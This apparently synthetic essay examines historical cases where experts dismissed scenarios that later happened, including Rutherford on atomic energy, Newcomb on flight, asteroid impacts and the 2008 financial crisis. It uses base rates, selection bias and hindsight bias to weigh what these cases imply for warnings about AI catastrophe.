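# Scenarios experts dismissed that later happened, and what they imply about AI risk

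## What it means for experts to dismiss a scenario

A dismissal is a statement by recognised experts that a scenario is impossible, too unlikely to plan for, or not a serious question. A scenario is any described course of events that could happen, such as a bank panic or an AI system escaping human control. Experts have dismissed a number of scenarios that later came about. Some leading physicists did so with atomic energy, and many economists and regulators with the banking collapse of 2008. Writers on the risks of AI cite such cases because many experts have also dismissed AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control caused by AI. Their argument has four steps:

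1. Recognised experts dismissed certain scenarios.
2. Those scenarios happened.
3. Many experts dismiss AI catastrophe in the same way.
4. Therefore their dismissal of AI catastrophe deserves little weight.

The opposite argument is that most prophecies of doom have failed, so a new one about AI deserves little weight.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) gives a personal version of the first argument. In 2015, as a journalist, he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He then wrote an article warning that speculation about a technology that did not yet exist was distracting the movement. He now says he was wrong, and that he trusts the people who were worried then "much, much more". He works for the grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. Events so far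 have confirmed the belief that AI would become powerful and important, but they have not tested the belief that it will end in catastrophe, and Matthews does not say they have.

Scott Alexander argues on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2024) that a single example of a mistaken prediction proves only that people are sometimes wrong, which hardly anyone denies. He applies this to people who cite old, mistaken fears about coffee as a reason not to fear AI. He also applies it to an argument he once liked, that experts who call superintelligent AI impossible may be wrong because an eminent physicist was wrong to call nuclear chain reactions impossible. Alexander writes that a stronger argument would have to show that failed claims of impossibility outnumber sound ones, such as the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, or that needless panics outnumber neglected dangers, such as tobacco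 and leaded petrol, and he doubts that anyone has counted them.

Even if the experts' dismissal carries no weight, as step 4 concludes, the other evidence about AI could still support a low probability.

### Grades of dismissal

The argument depends mostly on the words "in the same way", and experts dismiss scenarios in several ways. The strongest is to call a scenario impossible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes a report from AI100, a long-running study project based at Stanford University. The report's panel wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell objects that the panel gave no evidence. A flat claim of impossibility is at least easy to test, since a single occurrence refutes it.

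Other experts accept that a scenario could happen but consider it too unlikely, or too far off, to plan for. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparations take as well as when the danger arrives. For example, if a large asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare. A single occurrence does not prove this kind of dismissal wrong. A homeowner who declines expensive flood insurance may have decided sensibly even if the house later floods.

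An expert can also dismiss a scenario without assessing how likely it is. When Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking called for attention to the dangers of AI, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, likened such fears to those of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. The comparison characterizes the people who are worried and doesn't estimate the danger, so no outcome could show it to be false. If the scenario does happen, the expert's fault is to have left a real question unexamined. Russell gathered this and similar remarks in order to rebut them, and they don't show how many AI researchers would have agreed.

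Silence doesn't belong in any of these grades, because an expert who has never considered a scenario has not dismissed it. In 2015 Matthews drew comfort from the fact that computer scientists were not issuing joint statements about AI and that banks and insurers were not preparing for a shock. He treated their silence as a judgment about the risk, but has since concluded that these institutions were worse at prediction than he had thought, or had less reason to attempt it.

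An expert who gave a scenario an honest low probability has not dismissed it, even if it later happened. The test of such estimates is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives 5 per cent to each of a hundred scenarios, and sees five of them happen, is perfectly calibrated, though an account of only those five could make her look incompetent. But experts seldom give a number, which makes their calibration hard to check. Gary McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, searched the unclassified versions of recent National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies. The agencies had a standard scale of probability words running from "remote" to "almost certainly", but their analysts rarely used it and much preferred "could", which no outcome can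 contradict. Many historical dismissals are just as vague, so it is hard to say whether the expert meant one chance in five or one in ten thousand.

### The cases missing from the list

McClelland's remedy is to keep score with signal detection theory, a method that grew out of the problem of spotting aircraft on radar. The operator can raise an alert or stay quiet, and there is either an aircraft or there is none, which makes four combinations. Public warnings sort in the same way:

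| | The scenario happened | The scenario did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned of it | Vindicated warning | False alarm, or a disaster that precautions averted |
| Nobody warned of it | Surprise | Justified quiet |

Strictly, a warning is a false alarm only if the event does not happen and would not have happened even without precautions. The second condition is needed because a public warning can lead people to prevent what it describes. It is unnecessary for McClelland's radar operator, whose alert does not affect whether an aircraft is there.

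Every case in steps 1 and 2 of the argument comes from the top left cell. Suppose someone collects twenty warnings that experts dismissed and that came true. If experts dismissed another twenty that came to nothing, half of all dismissed warnings were right. If they dismissed another 1,980, one in a hundred was right. The list of twenty would be the same in both cases. The difference is the base rate, which is how often a kind of event happens among all the cases where it could have, and nobody can work it out without counting the false alarms. Dismissive experts also look more reliable when disasters are very rare, because an expert who dismisses every warning will be right nearly every time but will be no help when a disaster does happen.

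The theory also treats an observer's ability to tell real dangers from harmless ones separately from the amount of evidence the observer wants before raising an alarm. Someone who demands a lot of evidence will miss more disasters than an equally able colleague who demands little, but will raise fewer false alarms. McClelland suggests that a famous error of one kind pushes people towards the other. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark, in the Persian Gulf, did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. A string of missed disasters may therefore mean that the experts could not recognise danger, or only that they wanted a lot of evidence before raising an alarm, in which case demanding less would also produce more false alarms.

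Generalising only from cases that had the outcome of interest is known in political science as selection on outcomes. Barbara Geddes (1990) gives an example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown fast studied the ones that had, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled organised labour, and several scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes graded developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the grades with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, and repression accounted for 7 per cent of the variation,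 with a slightly negative slope.

Collections of vindicated warnings invite the same mistake. The best known is *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two former members of the US National Security Council staff. Big Think describes their method as "sifting through history to find past Cassandras", after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. From these cases they drew what they call a Cassandra coefficient, a set of 24 factors for judging present-day warnings, including warnings about AI. Larry Garber's (2017) review of the book lists several of these factors, such as that the predicted event has never happened before or that the person predicting it has an off-putting personality. Many predictions that fit both descriptions turn out to be wrong, and a book made up mostly of successes cannot show how many.

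Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who picks stocks for a living, tries the coefficient on the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the book's own cases. By his scoring, they would have earned a somewhat low priority. He also scored warnings ranging from al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s to the shortage of internet addresses, and each came out as "maybe". He says he ignores most people who warn that a particular company is in trouble, because the warnings that prove right look too much like the ones that prove wrong. His scoring is one person's judgement, and he expects Clarke and Eddy would dispute it, but the further trials test the coefficient on cases chosen by someone else, which it needed.

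Case studies are still useful, because a single case can show how a dismissal came about, which a count cannot. David Collier and James Mahoney also warn, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, that accusations of selection bias often get stuck on what the cases are supposed to explain and what they should be compared with. For AI, the right comparison might be every warning of disaster, only warnings from people with technical knowledge, or only warnings about new technologies, and the base rate could differ a good deal among these groups.

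### Hindsight bias

People who study a dismissed scenario that later happened already know the outcome, so hindsight bias can affect their judgment. This is the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in three experiments with students in Israel, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The students then divided 100 per cent among four possible outcomes according to how likely each had been. Fischhoff assigned them at random to five groups. One group read the passage alone. For each of the others he added a final sentence giving one of the four outcomes as what had really happened, so three of those four groups read something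 false. These are the average probabilities from one run, with twenty students in each group:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions covering four events. In all 24 comparisons, participants rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This roughly doubled the odds they gave it, and the odds rose most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, as dismissed scenarios usually do. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students told that the British had won gave much more weight to the remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses than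 students told that the Gurkhas had won.

Some of this could be legitimate learning from the outcome, and nobody can say what the correct probability of a one-off war was. The second and third experiments are therefore more informative. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who had not known it, and it gained 8.7. Historians also have to guess what other people could see at the time when they decide who should have known.

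In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their estimates. More of the events they had called extremely unlikely or impossible took place than their estimates implied. Yet the students believed that almost none of the events they remembered rating as improbable had happened. Hindsight thus makes past experts look more foolish than they were, and it also hides how often supposedly impossible events occur.

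Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's page on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a public catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, in 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderate to large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other, from 2024, has a nearly identical design and summary and may draw on the same data. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), covers a much wider literature that found the bias in many laboratory and real-world settings. The existence of the bias seems well supported, but its size in any given historical judgement is much less certain.

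Fischhoff took his inspiration partly from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the Pearl Harbor attack. In his chapter *Hindsight bias*, he credits her with showing how the bias led people to blame the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals that were buried in noise. Steve Chan's *The Intelligence of Stupidity* (1979) argues that case studies of failed warnings carry important biases themselves, and that readers should be cautious with explanations that come after the fact. By Fischhoff's account, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might do some good.

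### Four questions for each case

Reconstruction of that kind comes down to four questions.

1. Who warned, and on what grounds? Some people would have warned whatever the facts were. Bayesian Investor makes this point about specialists who call pandemic precautions inadequate: he would expect to hear it however well the authorities were doing. A warning counts for more if its author would have kept quiet had the evidence been different.
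2. Who dismissed it, and on what grounds? The answer should settle which grade of dismissal it was, and whether the experts knew the relevant subject or a neighbouring one.
3. What was knowable then? Dated documents are the best evidence, and even these are easy to read backwards. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, propose that historians write down what they expect closed archives to contain before the archives open, with a level of confidence attached, partly as a guard against hindsight bias.
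4. What changed minds? If experts came round because of a measurement or an argument that was available earlier, they had been too slow. If only the event itself persuaded them, the warning may have been a good guess that nobody at the time could have told from a bad one.

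## Nuclear energy, powered flight and asteroid impacts

Most versions of the nuclear argument cite Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. On 11 September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who looked to atoms for a source of power were talking moonshine. Reports differ on how far he went. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version with two conditions, "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". In the Times account, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints, Rutherford called the bombardment of atoms a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal Nature, quoted only "the merest moonshine". The Ashburton Guardian, a New Zealand paper, reported in *Splitting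 the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine, and it gave no conditions. In Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), the editors cite a still stronger version from a biography of Rutherford, in which he added that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

### The physics that Rutherford left out

Rutherford was thinking of a 1932 experiment in his laboratory, in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei in two by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton had carried. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, and the machine had to accelerate all of them. At one million electronvolts per proton, the experimenters would use about six million times as much energy as they got back. Nuclei also repel protons, because both carry a positive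 charge.

This calculation assumes that the experimenter has to supply the energy for every projectile, but a chain reaction produces its own projectiles. James Chadwick, also at the Cavendish, had discovered the neutron in 1932, and since it has no charge, nuclei do not repel it. Suppose a nucleus absorbs one neutron, splits and releases two. Those two neutrons can split two more nuclei and release four. After 80 rounds there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium, and the experimenter would have supplied only the first. In practice many neutrons escape or are absorbed without splitting a nucleus. The reaction keeps going if, on average, at least one neutron from each split causes another split.

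Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany that spring, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he realised that an element that released two neutrons when it absorbed one could, in a large enough mass, sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element it was, and he had never worked in nuclear physics. But he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he took the military danger seriously. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty, which was the only way to keep it secret.

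Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium, which looked unstable because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England". Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried and failed to raise the £2,000 Szilard wanted to test the elements one by one. Szilard also took Rutherford a scheme for a chain reaction with charged particles. According to Badash and colleagues, it was obviously impractical, and Szilard told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. In 1938 Szilard tested indium, which did not work either, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

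In the same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms have little more than half the mass of uranium atoms, so this made no sense if neutrons only chipped pieces off a nucleus. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission, and that each split released about 200 million electronvolts. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter. In March, he and Walter Zinn at Columbia University in New York detected the extra neutrons that a chain reaction would need. A group led by the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and another group in Paris also found them. Fermi's team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942.

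Physicists changed their minds quickly once they saw experimental evidence. When Luis Alvarez brought the news of fission to Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley, Oppenheimer "proved" that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the pulses from splitting nuclei on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

It is harder to say what physicists could have known earlier. They disagreed about nuclear energy, so Rutherford did not speak for a consensus. Albert Einstein was sceptical in 1934, and in January 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical energy seemed. But Lev Landau remarked in 1934 that a neutron reaction that released more neutrons would make nuclear energy practical, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935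 Nobel lecture. Badash and colleagues point out that the known masses of atoms already implied that splitting heavy ones would release energy, yet hardly anyone seems to have considered it.

Some of the warnings were wrong too. Since 1903, people had speculated that an experiment might set off all the matter on Earth. Robert Millikan, the head of the California Institute of Technology, replied that the Creator had made the world foolproof and that man was "powerless to do any titanic physical damage". He was right that an experiment would not destroy the planet, but atomic bombs later destroyed cities.

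### What Rutherford privately thought

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford did not believe his own dismissal. According to Backreaction's summary of his paper, Jenkin thinks Rutherford saw how neutrons might release nuclear energy, foresaw a terrible weapon, and deliberately talked the idea down to postpone it.

Some of Rutherford's other remarks fit this. In 1916 he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would discover how to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took the suggestion as a real intuition, though Badash and colleagues think it could have been idle chatter.

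Other evidence counts against the idea that Rutherford was concealing his views. He wrote to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago, and that he slept soundly at night. This was a private letter, so he had no public to mislead. Cockcroft, in *The Early Days of the Canadian and British Atomic Energy Projects*, remembered him as sceptical throughout his years at the Cavendish. In a lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy. He would hardly have mentioned this if he were trying to hide the danger. He probably thought success unlikely but kept watching for it. If Jenkin is right, though, Rutherford's famous dismissal is little evidence of what he believed.

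### Fermi's "remote possibility"

Early in 1939, before anyone had detected the extra neutrons, Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep work on fission secret from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to raise this with Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

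Szilard told this story into a tape recorder some two decades later, so the figure rests on one man's memory. If it is accurate, Fermi may have been well calibrated even though the chain reaction happened. Fermi and Rabi disagreed about what to do with such a number. Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

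The exchange has become popular with people who worry about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ends its retelling with Fermi reconsidering after Rabi's reply. In Szilard's own account, the disagreement lasted. Badash and colleagues date Fermi's change of position to March, when Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded him to delay publication. The experiments had already found neutrons by then, and that result seems to have moved him more than Rabi's argument did. He went back to favouring publication when the Paris group published first.

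Even then, several experts thought a bomb was out of reach. Bohr reasoned in April 1939 that separating enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions easily, would take the entire efforts of a country. This was a fair estimate, and the United States later built industrial plants to do it. In Britain the government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, believed nobody could make a bomb, and uranium research nearly stopped. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls revived it in the spring of 1940 by calculating that a bomb needed a few kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons.

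### Newcomb, the New York Times and the Wrights

Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of his time, wrote several articles on why people could not yet fly. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he answered that the airship's arrival depended first on making "the requisite scientific discoveries". In his best-known verdict, quoted in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, he considered it as good as proved that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

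He gave more detailed reasons in The Independent on 22 October 1903. *The Prospects for Flying*, an article in a Utah newspaper, summarised the one about size. If an inventor enlarges a machine without changing its shape, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long weighs eight times as much and has four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing carries twice the load. The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. A designer can also change the shape or use a lighter structure.

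Newcomb's other objection was about landing. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reproduces, he pointed out that speed alone keeps an aeroplane up, and that once the pilot stops "he falls a dead mass". He did not believe that any inventor had a solution even on paper. Glider pilots had been landing since the 1890s by coming down while still moving and tilting the wings up at the last moment to get more lift at a lower speed. But in the same article, as quoted by Today in Science History, Newcomb thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would bring natural forces capable of carrying people between continents faster than a bird.

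In October 1903 Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to launch a piloted machine over the Potomac, and it fell into the river. On 9 October the New York Times ran an editorial headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". The writer estimated, from the time a bird might need to evolve wings, that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a real flying machine in one to ten million years (EAA, *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*). This reads more as sarcasm than as a forecast, and a newspaper is not an expert in flight. After Langley's second failure, another editorial on 10 December urged him to stop wasting his time (quoted in Futility Closet, *Pie in the Sky*, 2011). Wilbur and Orville Wright flew at Kitty Hawk a week later, 69 days after the first editorial.

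The Wrights' aeroplane was made of wood, cloth and wire, with a petrol engine. It needed no new metal or force, so Newcomb was wrong even about what was possible with known materials. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (October 1908) described him as still unimpressed by progress that the public thought very great. By then the Wrights had flown more than 20 miles without landing, and Wilbur was giving public demonstrations in France.

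The Wright brothers also misjudged powered flight. In the summer of 1901 their new glider produced much less lift than the published figures had led them to expect, and Wilbur told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. He was reacting to a real discrepancy, and he kept working on it. Back home, the brothers tested some 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They also found that the Smeaton coefficient, a standard number in the lift equation, was about 0.0033 rather than the usual 0.005, which meant that engineers had been overestimating lift by about half. The brothers flew two years after Wilbur's forecast, so he was off by a factor of 25 despite having more practical knowledge of gliding than almost anyone alive. In a speech in Paris in 1908, he admitted to the forecast and said that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

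### Failure of nerve and failure of imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used both stories to distinguish two kinds of forecasting error. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they point to. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and he does not allow for that possibility. Clarke classed Newcomb's dismissal of flight as a failure of nerve and Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as a failure of imagination.

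Clarke's classification of Newcomb is mostly right. The engine, the materials and the landing method all existed, and Newcomb could have found the mistake in his argument about size by calculation. But he also lacked some facts, because accurate figures for lift did not exist until the Wrights measured them, and they did not publish their tables at the time. Wilbur's pessimism in 1901 came from the same lack of accurate figures. He did not imagine that the accepted ones could be so wrong until he had checked them.

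Whether Rutherford fits Clarke's definition depends on which version of his speech one accepts. With the conditions attached, his statement was true, because nobody in 1933 had the means or the knowledge to get useful energy from atoms. In his 1936 lecture he named part of what was missing, so he does not fully meet the definition. If he said "not likely ever", he failed in the way Clarke describes. Closer to a failure of nerve are the physicists who had the atomic masses but never asked what would happen if a heavy nucleus split. Fermi fits neither description, because he allowed for the missing fact and gave it a probability.

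The distinction is useful because a careful outsider can sometimes catch a failure of nerve by checking the argument. Nobody could have caught Rutherford's omission that way. Even Szilard, who guessed the right mechanism, could not find the element in five years. But sorting old cases is open to hindsight bias, because it is easy to decide afterwards which facts were relevant.

### How astronomers won acceptance for asteroid risk

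Experts and officials can also come to accept a risk before it causes a catastrophe. For much of the twentieth century, many geologists were reluctant to explain anything important on Earth by impacts from space. This view became harder to defend in 1960, when Eugene Shoemaker and two colleagues found coesite, a form of quartz produced under enormous pressure, at Meteor Crater in Arizona. Once it was clear that large objects had hit the Earth, ignoring the possibility of another impact was closer to what Clarke called a failure of nerve.

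In 1980 Luis Alvarez, the physicist who had told Oppenheimer about fission, published a paper in Science with his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel. They had measured iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, in a thin layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. The layer contained about 30 times the normal amount at Gubbio in Italy and about 160 times in Denmark. They concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had caused the extinction. Many palaeontologists objected, and some thought volcanoes were a better explanation. In 1985 a New York Times editorial said astronomers should leave it to astrologers to look for the causes of earthly events in the stars. But other laboratories repeated the measurement and found the same layer around the world. In 1991 researchers identified a buried crater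 of the right age, about 180 kilometres wide, at Chicxulub in Mexico. This persuaded most specialists that an impact had caused the mass extinction 66 million years ago.

Astronomers who proposed spending money on a search for asteroids that might hit Earth complained of a "giggle factor" among officials and journalists. In 1989, astronomers spotted an asteroid a few hundred metres across only after it had passed within about 700,000 kilometres of Earth. The following year, Congress told NASA to study the problem. In 1992, a NASA working group proposed a network of telescopes called the Spaceguard Survey, which it named after a system in one of Arthur C. Clarke's novels.

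Its supporters also calculated the risk to each person. If an impact large enough to kill a quarter of humanity happens once in 500,000 years, each person's chance of dying in one is 1 in 2 million a year, or about 1 in 27,000 over a 75-year life. In Nature in January 1994, Clark Chapman and David Morrison put the lifetime risk for an American at around 1 in 20,000, with wide uncertainty. This was about the same as the risk of dying in a plane crash, which people took seriously.

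That July, telescopes around the world watched more than 20 fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 strike Jupiter, as astronomers had predicted a year earlier. The collisions left dark scars, some as large as the Earth. Anyone could now see that such impacts still happened, although scientists learned little from the comet about how often one would hit a much smaller planet. While the fragments were still falling, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to catalogue large objects near Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and by 2011 it estimated that it had done so. None of those it found was on course to hit Earth in the next century, so taking the danger seriously had led scientists to lower their estimate of it.

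Smaller asteroids have had less attention. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those above 140 metres by 2020, but NASA had found fewer than half by then. In 2013 an object only about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, injuring more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. The explosion added to the urgency, but the main surveys had begun many years earlier.

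It was still unclear whether anyone could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moonlet about 160 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid and posed no threat to Earth. The collision shortened the moonlet's orbital period of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 32 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

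Supporters of asteroid surveys had advantages that Szilard lacked in the 1930s. They could date craters, use them to estimate how often impacts occur, and calculate where a known asteroid would be decades later. The search cost little, and hardly anyone stood to lose from it. Szilard had no earlier chain reaction to cite, and until 1939 he did not know which element could sustain one.

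## The financial crisis of 2008

Economists in the 2000s had centuries of banking panics to study, yet few expected one in the United States. House prices there peaked in 2006 and then fell, and more borrowers stopped paying their mortgages. Banks had packaged many of those mortgages into securities and sold them around the world. During 2007 and 2008, lenders lost confidence in the firms that held the securities. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, and the worst global recession since the 1930s followed.

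### Rajan's argument about pay and hidden risk

On 27 August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at the annual gathering of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The theme that year was the legacy of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Rajan began his talk, published in *The Greenspan Era* (2005), by saying that the views were his own. The full paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), is mainly about how pay affects the risks that people in finance take.

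In the 1950s and 1960s, bank managers earned mostly fixed salaries. They gained little from a risky loan that paid off, and if they lent badly, depositors might rush to withdraw their money. By 2005, mutual funds, hedge funds and pension funds managed much of the public's savings, and their managers earned more when returns were higher and when the fund was larger. Investors moved money into successful funds much faster than they withdrew it from poor ones, so a good year raised a manager's pay more than a bad year lowered it.

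Rajan's example was the usual hedge fund contract, which pays the manager 1 per cent of the assets plus 20 per cent of any returns above a minimum, often zero. Suppose the fund holds $1 billion. A safe investment returning 4 per cent earns the manager $18 million. A gamble with equal chances of gaining 30 per cent and losing 22 per cent has the same average return before fees, but it earns the manager $40 million on average, which is the fund's entire average gain.

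Investors try to guard against this by comparing managers with others who take similar risks, which gives managers a reason to take risks that investors can't see. The easiest to hide are tail risks, which pay a little in most years and very rarely cause a huge loss. Insurance companies and pension funds had begun to take such risks by selling guarantees against companies defaulting on their debts. A guarantee might bring in $1 million a year, with a 1 in 50 chance each year of costing $60 million. It loses money on average, but a manager who sells it has about an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a payout and looking skilled.

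Managers have a reason to copy each other's visible investments, because clients forgive losses that other managers share. (Forecasters may have a similar reason to stay near the consensus.) If many managers buy the same overpriced assets, prices rise further and a sudden fall becomes more likely. Such a fall triggers the hidden losses. Rajan thought low interest rates made this worse. When rates are low, for example, an insurer that has promised fixed payments may have to buy riskier assets to meet them.

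Rajan did not expect banks to restrain any of this. They could sell most of the loans they made, so they had a reason to supply whatever was in demand, including risky "interest-only" mortgages. But they usually kept the part of each package of loans that took the first losses. When Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, frightened investors moved their money into banks, and the banks lent it to companies that needed it. Rajan warned that this might not happen again. If some banks had losses and nobody knew which ones, banks might stop trusting each other, and then "the inter-bank market could freeze up".

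Rajan thought the changes in finance had, on balance, made the world much better off, and he did not forecast a crisis. He thought the changes might also have raised the probability of a "catastrophic meltdown", though he still considered that probability small. He wrote that nobody would know whether the worry was serious until something tested the system. He recommended modest precautions, such as having managers put some of their own wealth into the funds they ran.

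### The replies at Jackson Hole

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the formal reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He set out what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which held that new financial instruments let institutions spread their risks and so made the whole system more resilient. Individual investors might be taking more risk, he said, but this didn't mean the system was. He also doubted that managers' pay was a problem. Most managers worked for institutions that expected to be in business for a long time, he argued, and their clients were often sophisticated, so both institutions and clients had good reason to prevent reckless bets. He added that regulating pay could backfire, as it had when a 1993 tax change encouraged companies to pay executives in stock options.

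Kohn's main evidence was recent experience. Output and inflation had been much steadier for twenty years, and between 2001 and 2003 share prices had plunged and defaults had risen without cutting off the supply of credit. Rajan had already answered this in his paper. Someone who sells disaster insurance reports steady profits until the disaster, so a calm period is weak evidence about tail risk. If the chance of a crisis were 0.5 per cent a year, twenty years would pass without one about 90 per cent of the time. If the chance were 2 per cent a year, twenty years would still pass without a crisis about 67 per cent of the time. Rajan also pointed out that a fall in share prices may do less damage than losses on loans, so 2001 to 2003 might not have been the right test of the system.

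Kohn acknowledged that markets make mistakes and that people might overestimate what central banks could do for them, but he reasoned that the danger did not justify the remedy. He and Rajan both thought a disaster unlikely. Like Fermi and Rabi in 1939, they disagreed about how much precaution was warranted when the probability was small.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was harsher. Joseph Walker, in his interview *Raghuram Rajan*, quotes him attacking the paper's "basic, slightly Luddite premise". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Oren Etzioni later made a similar comparison about people who worry about AI. Rajan told Walker that his critics thought he opposed financial innovation and wanted to go back to heavily regulated banking, but he had explicitly said in the paper that he did not want to return to a system dominated by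 banks.

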